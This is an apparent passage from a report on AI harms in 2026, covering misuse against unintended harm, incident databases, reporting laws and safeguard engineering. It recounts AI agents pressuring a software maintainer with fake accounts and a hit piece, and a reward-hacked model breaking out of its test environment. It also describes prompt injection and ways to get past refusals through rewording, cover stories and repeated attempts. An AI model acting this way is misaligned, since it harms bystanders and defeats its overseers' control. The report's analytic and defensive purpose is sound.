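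The British test provides stronger evidence of recklessness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that it replayed the scenario and told the model its target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, so a mistaken belief about the target cannot fully explain them.

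The way developers train agents may be part of the cause. Some reinforcement-learning tasks have flaws that let a model earn the reward by cheating. This "reward hacking" exploits an imperfect proxy, much as flattery did with ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal. In April 2026 Anthropic found faults in more than 10% of the training tasks it was using, ranging from opportunities to cheat to tasks that did not work.

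To test the effect, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can make a model more likely to do harm to succeed. It does not show how much such rewards contributed to the real incidents, because the experimental model's training was unusually bad and Anthropic believes there were other causes.

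### An attack without an attacker

Several of these events would look like crimes to an outsider. Hugging Face had to contain an intrusion before it knew the source was an OpenAI test. The White House task force described the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October as "unauthorized and fraudulent use". Fraud normally involves someone who means to deceive, but no person meant to deceive the Philadelphia police with the false tip they received.

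The example of Bob's garage helps separate what the people intended from what the model aimed at. Anthropic's staff would have run the same tests whether or not a real company lost data, so they did not intend the loss. The model broke in as a step towards the flag, and the task would have given it no reason to do so if the flag had been available without a break-in. In this limited sense, the model aimed at the intrusion even though no person did, whether or not the model is conscious.

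These incidents are still unintended harm, because no person sought them. But they can be harder to manage than many other accidents, because an agent that meets an obstacle may try one way around it after another. A dispatcher who checks a misread licence plate, by contrast, is dealing with an error that stays the same while it is being checked. Anyone containing such an agent has to plan as though it were an intruder.

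It still matters to victims that no human attacker was involved, because a criminal who steals login details may sell them or demand money. In the July incidents, Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and it contacted the victims to help repair the damage. Such help is possible only if someone finds out where the agent came from.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

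In February 2026, an AI agent in ordinary use published a post attacking a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, after he rejected a code change it had submitted. The agent, known as MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people operate their own agents. Anthropic (2026) describes the post as a "personalized hit piece" meant to coerce the maintainer into reversing his decision, and treats the case as a real-world warning about misaligned agents.

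That interpretation assumes that the person running the agent did not ask for the attack, which no one can confirm from the post alone. The operator might have ordered it, which would be deliberate misuse. Or the operator might have told the agent to be combative and never accept a refusal, without expecting it to turn on a named person. Or the operator might have asked only for useful contributions to software and then stopped paying attention. In all three cases, the agent could have written the same post and done the same damage to the volunteer's reputation.

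The operator's own explanation would help only a little, since someone who had ordered the attack would have reason to blame the software. Better evidence would include the agent's standing instructions, any messages sent to it between the rejection and the post, and whether the operator took the post down after learning about it. The victim can't see the instructions or messages, and may not know whom to ask for them.

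### Tracing an agent to its operator

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the account behind an agent. It first divides harmful agents by whether the operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent, is benign or malicious. A malicious operator uses the agent to cause or assist harm, while a benign one does not seek the harm but may still be responsible for it. The table gives some of the paper's examples, and the last column also covers other people's intentions.

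| Operator | Source of the harm | Example | Who wanted the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | The agent misinterprets its goal or takes it too far | An agent told to keep customers from leaving starts to harass them | Nobody |
| Benign | The operator sets up the agent badly | A price-checking agent overwhelms another company's service | Nobody |
| Benign | Outside content redirects the agent | Instructions hidden in a web page make the agent leak data | The person who planted them |
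| Malicious | The operator's own purpose | A romance-scam agent talks to hundreds of victims | The operator |

Chocron and colleagues count the leak in the third row as unintentional harm, but it is also misuse, as Bengio and colleagues noted of such attacks. An investigator who identifies the operator in such a case has found another victim, or at most someone careless.

Tracing an agent to the account behind it is difficult because the evidence is split. The victim sees what the agent does but not which account is behind it. The company that hosts the language model has records linking each request to an account, but it does not see what the agent does elsewhere. In the Hugging Face case, this evidence was combined only when the company's investigation connected with OpenAI's. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can solve individual cases by combining records and using legal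 powers, but argue that this is too slow for large numbers of agents.

Their method is to plant a distinctive signal, called a canary, where the agent will read it. Suppose an agent is sending abusive messages to a shop. The shop reports the messages to an authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, who arranges a reply containing an unusual reference code. The agent passes the reply to its language model, so the code enters the records of the model's host. The investigator then tells the host the code and the few-minute window in which the agent probably read it, and the host searches for the matching account.

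A malicious operator could add a filter that removes or rewrites unusual codes. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues hide the signal in the meaning of the content, such as a particular combination of subject, tone and page layout. The agent needs this information to do its work, so a filter that removes it also makes the agent less useful.

Such features are less distinctive than a code, so the investigator needs several. Suppose each feature appears by chance in 5% of unrelated sessions, independently of the others, and the host handled 100,000 sessions in the relevant period. On average, 100,000 × 0.05*ᵏ* unrelated sessions would match all *k* features. That is about 0.6 sessions with four features, which leaves a serious risk of accusing the wrong person, and about 0.002 with six.

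Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with simple codes when operators did not try to evade them, and say the meaning-based signals withstood attempts at evasion. But the method works only while the agent is reading something the investigator can change, so it would not have helped the State Department with an agent that submitted a form and never returned. It also does not cover operators who run a model on their own computers, as the extortion group TITAN claims to do. And if a criminal is using a stolen key, investigators will first trace the activity to the key's legitimate owner.

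The method also creates a privacy risk. A government could use it to find a dissident whose agent publishes critical posts, just as it could use a language model to match an anonymous account to a name. Under the proposal, hosts must accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many they accept and keep records for auditing. These protections depend on who authorises the requests, and a host may find it hard to refuse a demand that is lawful in the country where it operates.

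An agent's standing instructions normally reach the model with each request, so the host's records may show what the operator wanted, even though finding the account alone does not. In a case like the matplotlib one, the records could show whether the operator had asked for an attack or only for better code.

### The planned European investigations

The operators in the 2026 test incidents are known, but which rules apply to them is disputed. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) also reported that some lawyers argue the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such testing.

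The exemption, in Article 2 of the Act, covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. That fits tests of unreleased models, including the internal research model that broke into a company's application. It fits tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 much less well, because Anthropic had been selling it since October 2025.

Article 2 also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. Anthropic could argue that it had planned a simulation and that the internet connection was a mistake. The Commission could reply that the test stopped being a simulation when it reached a real company. If the exemption depends on what the companies intended, a developer that failed to check its test environment could have fewer obligations than one that connected a model to the internet on purpose. Even exempt research must still comply with other EU law, including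 the rules on personal data.

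## What incident records count and what they miss

Seven cases cannot show how common each kind of harm is. Public databases list thousands of AI incidents, and in the broadest counts deliberate misuse makes up roughly 40% to 60% of the entries. But an incident enters a database only after someone notices it, reports it publicly and decides that it qualifies, and some harms are more likely than others to pass each of these steps.

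### Who reports, and what qualifies

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether the report describes a new incident, adds to an old one or falls outside the scope. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors a practical test of whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A near miss also qualifies if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank clerk stopping a customer from paying a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. Wrong chatbot answers that nobody relied on and demonstrations by security researchers usually do not qualify.

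The AI Incident Database covers both misuse and failure. *AI Incident Database*, a set of slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, explains that the database uses the word "incident" because "accidents" would not cover intended harms.

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts reports from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the repository's definition of an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. Taken literally, this definition fits a car crash much better than a hospital's use, over years, of a score that causes sicker patients to be passed over.

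The third large source is a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which finds incidents in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a long-running story may be counted more than once. The OECD is still developing a way for people to submit reports directly.

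### How press coverage skews the records

All three databases depend heavily on journalism. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reports are likely to be overrepresented. Harms to marginalised groups, harms inside private organisations and harms that look like ordinary administration may be underrepresented. The hospital score caused harm of all three kinds, and it took a research study to expose it. Journalists are more likely to notice a faked video of a politician, because it is made to be seen.

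Some misuse also stays hidden. A company that pays an extortionist has reason to keep quiet, and many of the police officers who tracked their partners went unnoticed until a victim complained. It is therefore hard to say how far the records exaggerate misuse, but a large difference in coverage could make misuse look much more common than it is. Suppose AI systems cause 9,000 unintended harms and 1,000 deliberate ones in a year, and the press covers 2% of the unintended harms and 20% of the deliberate ones. The records would then show 180 unintended harms and 200 deliberate ones, so misuse would make up 53% of the records but only 10% of the harms.

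Trends in incident counts are hard to interpret. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts from Stanford's AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and calls such figures severe underestimates. More incidents do not necessarily mean that each use of AI has become more dangerous. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) found that AI use was growing substantially faster than incidents, although its incident index combined actual harms with lawsuits and misuse that companies had stopped.

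### Why the share of misuse falls from 43% to 8%

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the largest analysis so far, combines all three databases. It merged duplicate records and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. It placed 43% in the category "malicious actors and misuse" and 13% in "AI system safety, failures and limitations". Among the 1,901 incidents involving companies that filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the event, misuse made up only 8% and system safety 30%.

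The reversal occurred because far fewer misuse incidents could be matched. Only about 150 of the 3,828 misuse incidents (4%) remained, compared with about half of the system-safety incidents. For 1,706 of the misuse incidents, the records listed no organisation that had provided or deployed the AI system. A victim of a voice-cloning scam may never learn which software the scammer used, whereas the manufacturer of a crashed car is easy to identify.

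Missing names explain a little under half of the misuse incidents that dropped out. Many of the others presumably involved organisations that do not file with the SEC. OpenAI, for example, was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

Neither 43% nor 8% measures deliberate misuse as this report defines it, and the 13% for system safety leaves out much unintended harm. Under the paper's coding rules, the hospital score would probably count as discrimination, ChatGPT's flattery as overreliance and the shared chats as a loss of privacy. Of the unintended harms in the earlier cases, only the misread licence plates and the agents' unrequested actions clearly fit under system safety.

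Researchers also disagree about how to classify attacks on AI systems. In April 2026 hackers persuaded Meta's support chatbot to link other people's Instagram accounts to email addresses the hackers controlled. Allmendinger and colleagues coded this as a security vulnerability, a type they group with "system failures", although the hackers acted on purpose. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, instead lists attacks on AI systems under intentional harm.

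Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook contains a label closer to the distinction between unintended harm and misuse. Coders record whether each incident's harm arose from the use the provider intended, from misuse, or from a use the sources leave unclear. Harm from a system's errors, bias or design counts as intended use. For misuse, coders also record whether the deployer, a user or an outsider was responsible. This label would separate the hospital score from the extortion campaign regardless of the type of harm each caused. The paper gives no totals for the label, but the dataset released with it includes the label.

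Such totals would still depend on difficult judgements. Allmendinger and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to label incidents. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed closely with a person's, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That score covers all the labels together, and intent may be harder to judge than most. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, reports that its two human coders agreed least on a few distinctions, including the one between improper and malicious use.

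### Which harms companies disclose to investors

Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents with filings to see which harms companies warn about. US rules require registered companies to disclose "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. So a company has to disclose a harm to other people only if that harm could also cost the company money.

Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company did not mention in its filings either before or after the event. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of what the paper calls social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. For example, Alphabet had already warned investors about "harmful content" when Google's chatbot, Gemini, told a student to die in November 2024. But no Alphabet filing named the kind of harm that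 occurred that same month, when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that disclosure depends on whether anyone can make the company pay. People can complain or sue when a company violates their privacy, but damage to a country's press rarely gives any one person a legal claim. Fraud fits this explanation too. The filings missed 42% of fraud incidents, most of which involved a user or an outsider misusing the system. The losses fall mainly on the victims, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

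The evidence for the gap is strong because the gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet had warned in advance of the risk behind 66% of its system failures but none of its social system harms. But overall disclosure is probably lower than it looks, because a very general warning was enough for a match. For example, a Microsoft filing that said "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as covering false statements by the company's Bing chatbot.

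In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that filings never mentioned. That share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, so an investor who relied on the filings would learn about types of risk and almost nothing about who had been hurt.

### Why other counts by intent cannot be averaged

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The tracker tags about half as intentional, using MIT's broad definition of intent, which does not require a wish to do harm. In the tracker's data, the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. An early set of labels in the same database covered about 100 incidents and marked 72 as accidents. The rise of deepfakes may explain part of the change, but the two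 sets of labels also used different definitions.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classified 133 incidents reported to the same database between May and November 2025, putting 61% under misuse and 27% under unreliable outputs. The misuse category is very broad, since it includes "shadow AI", where staff use tools their employer has not approved. The 61% is also weak evidence because the paper's methods section contradicts these results, dating the 133 incidents to 2019–2025 and naming unreliable outputs and bias as the most common problems.

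*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving AI agents from 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. An adversary was involved in 109 of them, or 55%. Incidents with an adversary rose from 50 in 2025 to 59 in 2026, while incidents without an adversary rose from 13 to 77. Of the 72 incidents it describes as occurring "in the wild", 62 had no adversary.

In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) examined software before it had harmed anyone. They scanned 49,943 add-ons for OpenClaw, the program behind the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, and compared what each add-on declared with what its code and instructions did. They classified 163,754 mismatches by apparent intent and attributed 81.1% to oversights by developers. That group includes 8,004 mismatches whose intent the classifier could not determine.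 Without them, the share is 80.1%.

Counting mismatches also does not measure harm. The largest group is documentation errors, many of which would never hurt anyone, while a single add-on that steals passwords could hurt thousands of people. Wu and colleagues had people check a sample of the detected capabilities, but not the labels for intent.

| Source | What it counts | Share attributed to misuse, intent or an adversary |
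|---|---|---|
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 incidents from three databases | 43% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | 1,600 incidents from one database | About 50% |
| Huwyler | 133 incidents from the same database | 61% |
| *Replication of Agentic Security Events* | 199 incidents involving agents | 55% |
| Wu and colleagues | 163,754 mismatches in add-ons | 18.9% |

The simple average of these five shares is about 45%. Pooling all the entries gives about 20%, because the mismatches outnumber the other entries about 15 to one. Neither figure is a meaningful estimate of how common deliberate misuse is. The first three sources also draw on the AI Incident Database, so both figures count some incidents more than once. The table supports only the narrower conclusion that deliberate misuse is common among publicly reported incidents and less common among the defects a systematic scan finds.

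### What companies must report to governments

Mandatory reporting could correct some of the bias in press coverage, but the main laws cover only a small part of the harm. Article 73 of the EU AI Act concerns "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

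- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. The reports go to the authorities, not to the public.

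This definition does not depend on anyone's intent, and its clause on fundamental rights could cover a discriminatory score like the one in the hospital study. The definition leaves out near misses and minor harms. Article 73 also covers only high-risk systems, which probably excludes Grok's image generator and the coding agent the extortionist used.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

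- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The fourth kind requires no harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception. Developers have 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

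Probably none of the seven cases would qualify. The extortion campaign and the Grok images hurt many people but caused no catastrophe and no known deaths. The families suing OpenAI allege deaths, but OpenAI could reply that it never lost control of ChatGPT. When Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts in the British test, it deceived a software maintainer, not its developer. The law doesn't cover discrimination, loss of privacy or ordinary fraud unless they are part of something much larger.

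New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, so it has the same gaps. An earlier version of the Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that the Act covers models based on the resources used to train them, which are a poor guide to what an agent can do once it has tools and permissions. They also point out that developers of open-weight models have trouble observing incidents. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

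Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend to the organisations that build on and deploy these models, and to be less burdensome, since the Act gives some companies reasons to avoid it. Even a company willing to report needs other people to tell it about problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

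## How engineers prevent each kind of harm

To prevent ordinary failures, engineers estimate how often a system will go wrong for its likely users. To prevent misuse, they ask how much harm a determined person with limited time, money and skill could do with it. A system can do well by one measure and badly by the other.

### The average case and the worst case

The harm to expect from ordinary use is an average over everything people are likely to ask of the system:

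Average harm = Σ P(*x*) × H(*x*)

Here *x* is a kind of request, P(*x*) is its share of all requests, and H(*x*) is the harm it causes on average. The harm an adversary can do is a maximum:

Worst-case harm = max H(*a*), over all attacks *a* with cost(*a*) ≤ *B*

*B* is the adversary's budget, which includes money, time, skill and the number of attempts they can make before someone stops them.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant answers a million questions a month. In 10 cases it mistakes one customer for another, and in one more it answers an impostor who knows a customer's date of birth. Fixing the mix-ups would prevent 91% of these 11 wrongful disclosures. But the impostor's method would still work every time, so a woman whose former husband knows her date of birth would be no safer from him. The number of impostors could also rise quickly once people learned of the method.

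Both measures can start from the same failure rate. *Q* requests that each fail with probability *p* produce *Q* × *p* failures on average. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula to estimate failures at scale, but describes it as a first approximation that does not model adversarial behaviour. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts produce one failure on average. An adversary who needs only one success cares about the chance of getting at least one. If the attempts are independent, that chance is

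1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.368 = 0.632

or about 63%. After 5,000 attempts it is more than 99%.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each request its own probability *pᵢ* of producing a harmful answer. The chance of at least one harmful answer from *n* requests is then

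1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

If a model's safeguards fail on an average of one in 1,000 harmful requests, each request could have a 0.1% chance of getting through, or one request in 1,000 could always get through and the others never. In the second case, repeating one randomly chosen request 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of success, while trying all 1,000 is certain to succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues found in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) that because requests vary in this way, the share of harmful requests a model still blocks falls as a power of the number of attempts. This is slower than the exponential decline that would occur if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success.

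Adversaries also improve their chances by learning from their failures and sharing methods that work. The provider can learn too, and may ban an account long before its thousandth attempt.

A small test can give some warning of rare failures. Jones and colleagues point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, while models in use process billions a day. They measured how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the riskiest ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. The method assumes that later requests resemble the test requests, so it cannot forecast the risk from new kinds of attack.

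Averaging test results can hide the worst case. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates this with published results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers gave the model email addresses and measured how often it disclosed them. It never disclosed them when shown no examples of such a disclosure, but did so 51% of the time after one example and 84% after three. The average, 45%, would hide that the model resisted a casual attempt but often failed against a slightly more determined one. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore grade a system on its worst result and note whether the problem is isolated or widespread.

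### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could fail in ordinary use. Engineers can go through each step of a task and ask what could go wrong, how often and how badly. They cannot list every failure of a machine-learning system in advance, so they also need tests before launch and ways to notice and reverse failures afterwards.

**Testing by group** shows whether a good average hides poor results for some people. If a system has a 20% error rate for a group that makes up 5% of users and a 1% error rate for everyone else, its overall error rate is only about 2%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues apply the same principle to personal data by measuring leaks separately for each type.

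**Testing under changed conditions** shows whether a system still works when its surroundings differ from those in the laboratory. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared 34 models under six conditions. When the models answered from memory, an average of 12.0% of their answers contained a high-risk error. When they were given clean evidence, the average was 2.6%. A hospital that tested a model only with clean evidence could badly underestimate how often the model would make errors in messier conditions.

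The errors were also concentrated in a few questions. When the models answered from memory, more than half made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions, and many chose the same wrong answer. On those questions, a second model checking the first would catch fewer errors than the average error rates suggest.

**Staged release** means giving a new version to a small share of users before everyone else. If a trial produces no failures in *n* independent uses, engineers can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day in a service with a million daily conversations. A short trial can also miss harm that develops over months or that nobody measures, as when OpenAI's trial users seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o.

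**Monitoring** lets engineers keep looking for failures after launch. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Of the incidents that monitors did report, 11.0% were false alarms for generative AI, compared with 3.8% for the other services.

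Part of the difference arises because almost half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview. Many also used monitors adapted from other kinds of software. These monitors can detect slow or failed requests but not terrible answers, because those requests finish without an error. Chen and colleagues note that users often reported these answers.

Most of the serious incidents in the study were slowdowns or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid output. The 38.3% figure therefore does not measure how often monitors miss harm to people, which they may miss more often because it can occur outside the provider's systems. No server at the hospital would have recorded an error when a sick patient was not offered extra care.

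**Rollback** returns a system to an earlier version. It resolved 15.2% of the serious incidents at Microsoft, while code changes resolved only 7.6%, even though faulty code caused 21.5%. Engineers under time pressure often restore the service first and fix the fault later. But rollback cannot retrieve personal data that the faulty version has already disclosed.

Engineers could have applied these methods to the hospital risk score by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score, testing the score at a few hospitals with different populations, and following up with patients it did not select. If they had found a gap, hospitals could have gone back to their previous way of choosing patients while the manufacturer changed what the score predicted.

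### Threat modelling

A threat model describes who might attack or abuse a system, what they want and what they can do. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) breaks a threat down into an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. At the pharmacy, the asset is the woman's address, the adversary is her former husband, and the vulnerability is an identity check that relies on her date of birth, which he knows.

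Providers often can't tell what an adversary intends. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, a report on a meeting of AI experts, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) compare a general-purpose AI system to a hammer, which people can turn into a weapon or use carelessly. They note that a user's intent is hard to discern and may change, so the user's ability also matters when judging the danger. A threat model can include people who lie about their purpose, like the extortionist who told Claude Code that he was doing authorised security testing.

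Engineers have four main ways to limit what an adversary can do.

| Tool | How it limits the adversary | How the adversary may get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Restrict who can use a dangerous function, or how often | Stolen login details or extra accounts |
| Refusals | Make each harmful request less likely to work | Rewording, a cover story or repeated attempts |
| Abuse detection | Lets the provider ban users before they succeed | New accounts, or work split between several providers |
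| Removal of dangerous abilities | Makes the system less useful for harm even when it complies | Further training of an open model, or a different tool |

Banning accounts is much more effective if the provider also makes new accounts hard to obtain. Suppose a provider bans an account after 20 suspicious requests, and each request has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of getting past the safeguard. An adversary with one account has about a 2% chance of success. With 50 accounts, the adversary can make 1,000 attempts, and the chance rises to about 63%.

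A threat model for Grok would have started with a user who wants a sexual picture of a stranger and needs only a photo she has posted. xAI could have let people edit only their own photos, refused requests to undress anyone, suspended users who kept trying, and trained its image model on fewer sexual images.

### Removing hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Removing dangerous abilities matters most for open-weight models, whose developers cannot ban users. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from which it had tried to remove some hacking ability. Refusals might not be enough. After a US and UK evaluation of the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, NIST had reported that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking tasks.

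According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the newer model's hacking ability to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model was given the source code, a short hint and up to three attempts. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material and tasks left in.

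The share of tasks the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But an adversary may be able to try more than one target. If success on each target were independent, the chance of breaking into at least one of two would be 1 − 0.19², or 96.4%, for the released model and 99.1% for the model that failed 9.5% of tasks. The difference shrinks further with each additional target. Real targets may be harder than the test, which supplied a hint, but an adversary who needs only one success still benefits from having more targets to try.

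*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's test, so K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than K3 even after the removal. It also reports that DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%, which is more than K3.1 Pro solved after the removal but less than it would have solved without it.

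That result fits Moonshot's limited aim. The company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), but it did not promise a model that would be useless to hackers. Once the weights were public, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new test ranges. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. The results show that Kimi kept a great deal of hacking ability, though not how much better it would have done without the removal.

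The main limit of removing dangerous knowledge is that dangerous and useful abilities overlap. Finding a flaw in a program requires understanding how the program works, and so does being a good programming assistant. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the model's score on a demanding coding test as 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A model that codes this well can probably work out much about hacking without being trained on it specifically. Removal may work better for dangerous knowledge that overlaps less with a model's ordinary uses.

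Removing a model's ability to find software flaws also affects defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital that wants to repair its systems may get less help from a model that was weakened to hinder criminals.

### Are these two disciplines or one?

Some researchers think engineers should stop treating misuse and misbehaving AI as separate technical problems. Richard Ngo, who had studied the question at OpenAI, made this argument as a deliberate provocation in his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024). He observed that people currently use AI as a tool, but as AI systems become agents, someone who wants to misuse one will tell it to carry out a task by itself. Its behaviour may then look much like that of an agent that chose a harmful course without being told to.

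Ngo paired problems from misalignment research with problems from misuse research. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues harmful goals its developers did not want.

| Misalignment | Misuse | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring what an AI system does | Monitoring what users do with it | Much of the same monitoring equipment |
| Detecting a model that only appears to share its developers' aims | Detecting a model in which someone has planted a hidden trigger | Certain inputs cause a radical change in behaviour |
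| Stopping AI systems from sending each other hidden messages | Stopping users from talking a model out of its safeguards | An input leads a model to do something harmful |

Ngo added that who is involved can matter more than whether the problem is misuse or misalignment. For example, someone worried about terrorists building biological weapons might want to restrict open models, while someone worried about governments building such weapons might want more open models to help with defence, since governments will have powerful AI in any case. Ngo proposed thinking about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. He argued that those trying to stop such a group would usually not need to know whether its human or its AI members were in charge.

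The agent incidents of 2026 support Ngo's view on containment. Hugging Face had to shut out an OpenAI agent before knowing whether a person had sent it, and limits on internet access can stop an agent whether or not its operator wants it to attack.

Lin and colleagues argue instead that safety and security face different kinds of threat and need different "toolboxes". They illustrate this with a message from Alice to Bob. To detect accidental damage, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Suppose she writes "pay 120" and attaches the sum of the digits, 3. If interference changes the amount to 720, the digits add up to 9 and Bob notices the error. But a thief can change the amount to 920 and replace the checksum with 11. To detect the thief's change, Alice and Bob need a message authentication code, which Alice calculates with a secret key that only the two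 of them know.

The example also suggests that engineers can sometimes prevent accidents by preparing for an adversary, though Lin and colleagues do not discuss this. A message authentication code would catch almost all accidental damage too, whereas a checksum does little against a thief. But preparing for an adversary would not have fixed the hospital score. Strong passwords, refusals and abuse detection would have protected the software from intruders without revealing that cost was a poor measure of illness. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about a medical system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because it is biased.

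Ngo's argument is therefore strongest for agents. It covers misalignment, by which he means an AI system deciding by itself to do something bad, but not most of the unintended harms in the earlier cases. Neither the hospital score nor the cameras that misread licence plates made such a decision. Threat modelling and quality assurance remain separate disciplines for those systems, though the same engineers may need both. François and colleagues report that organisational, educational and cultural barriers already keep specialists in online abuse and specialists in responsible AI from sharing their tools and findings.

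### When safeguards conflict

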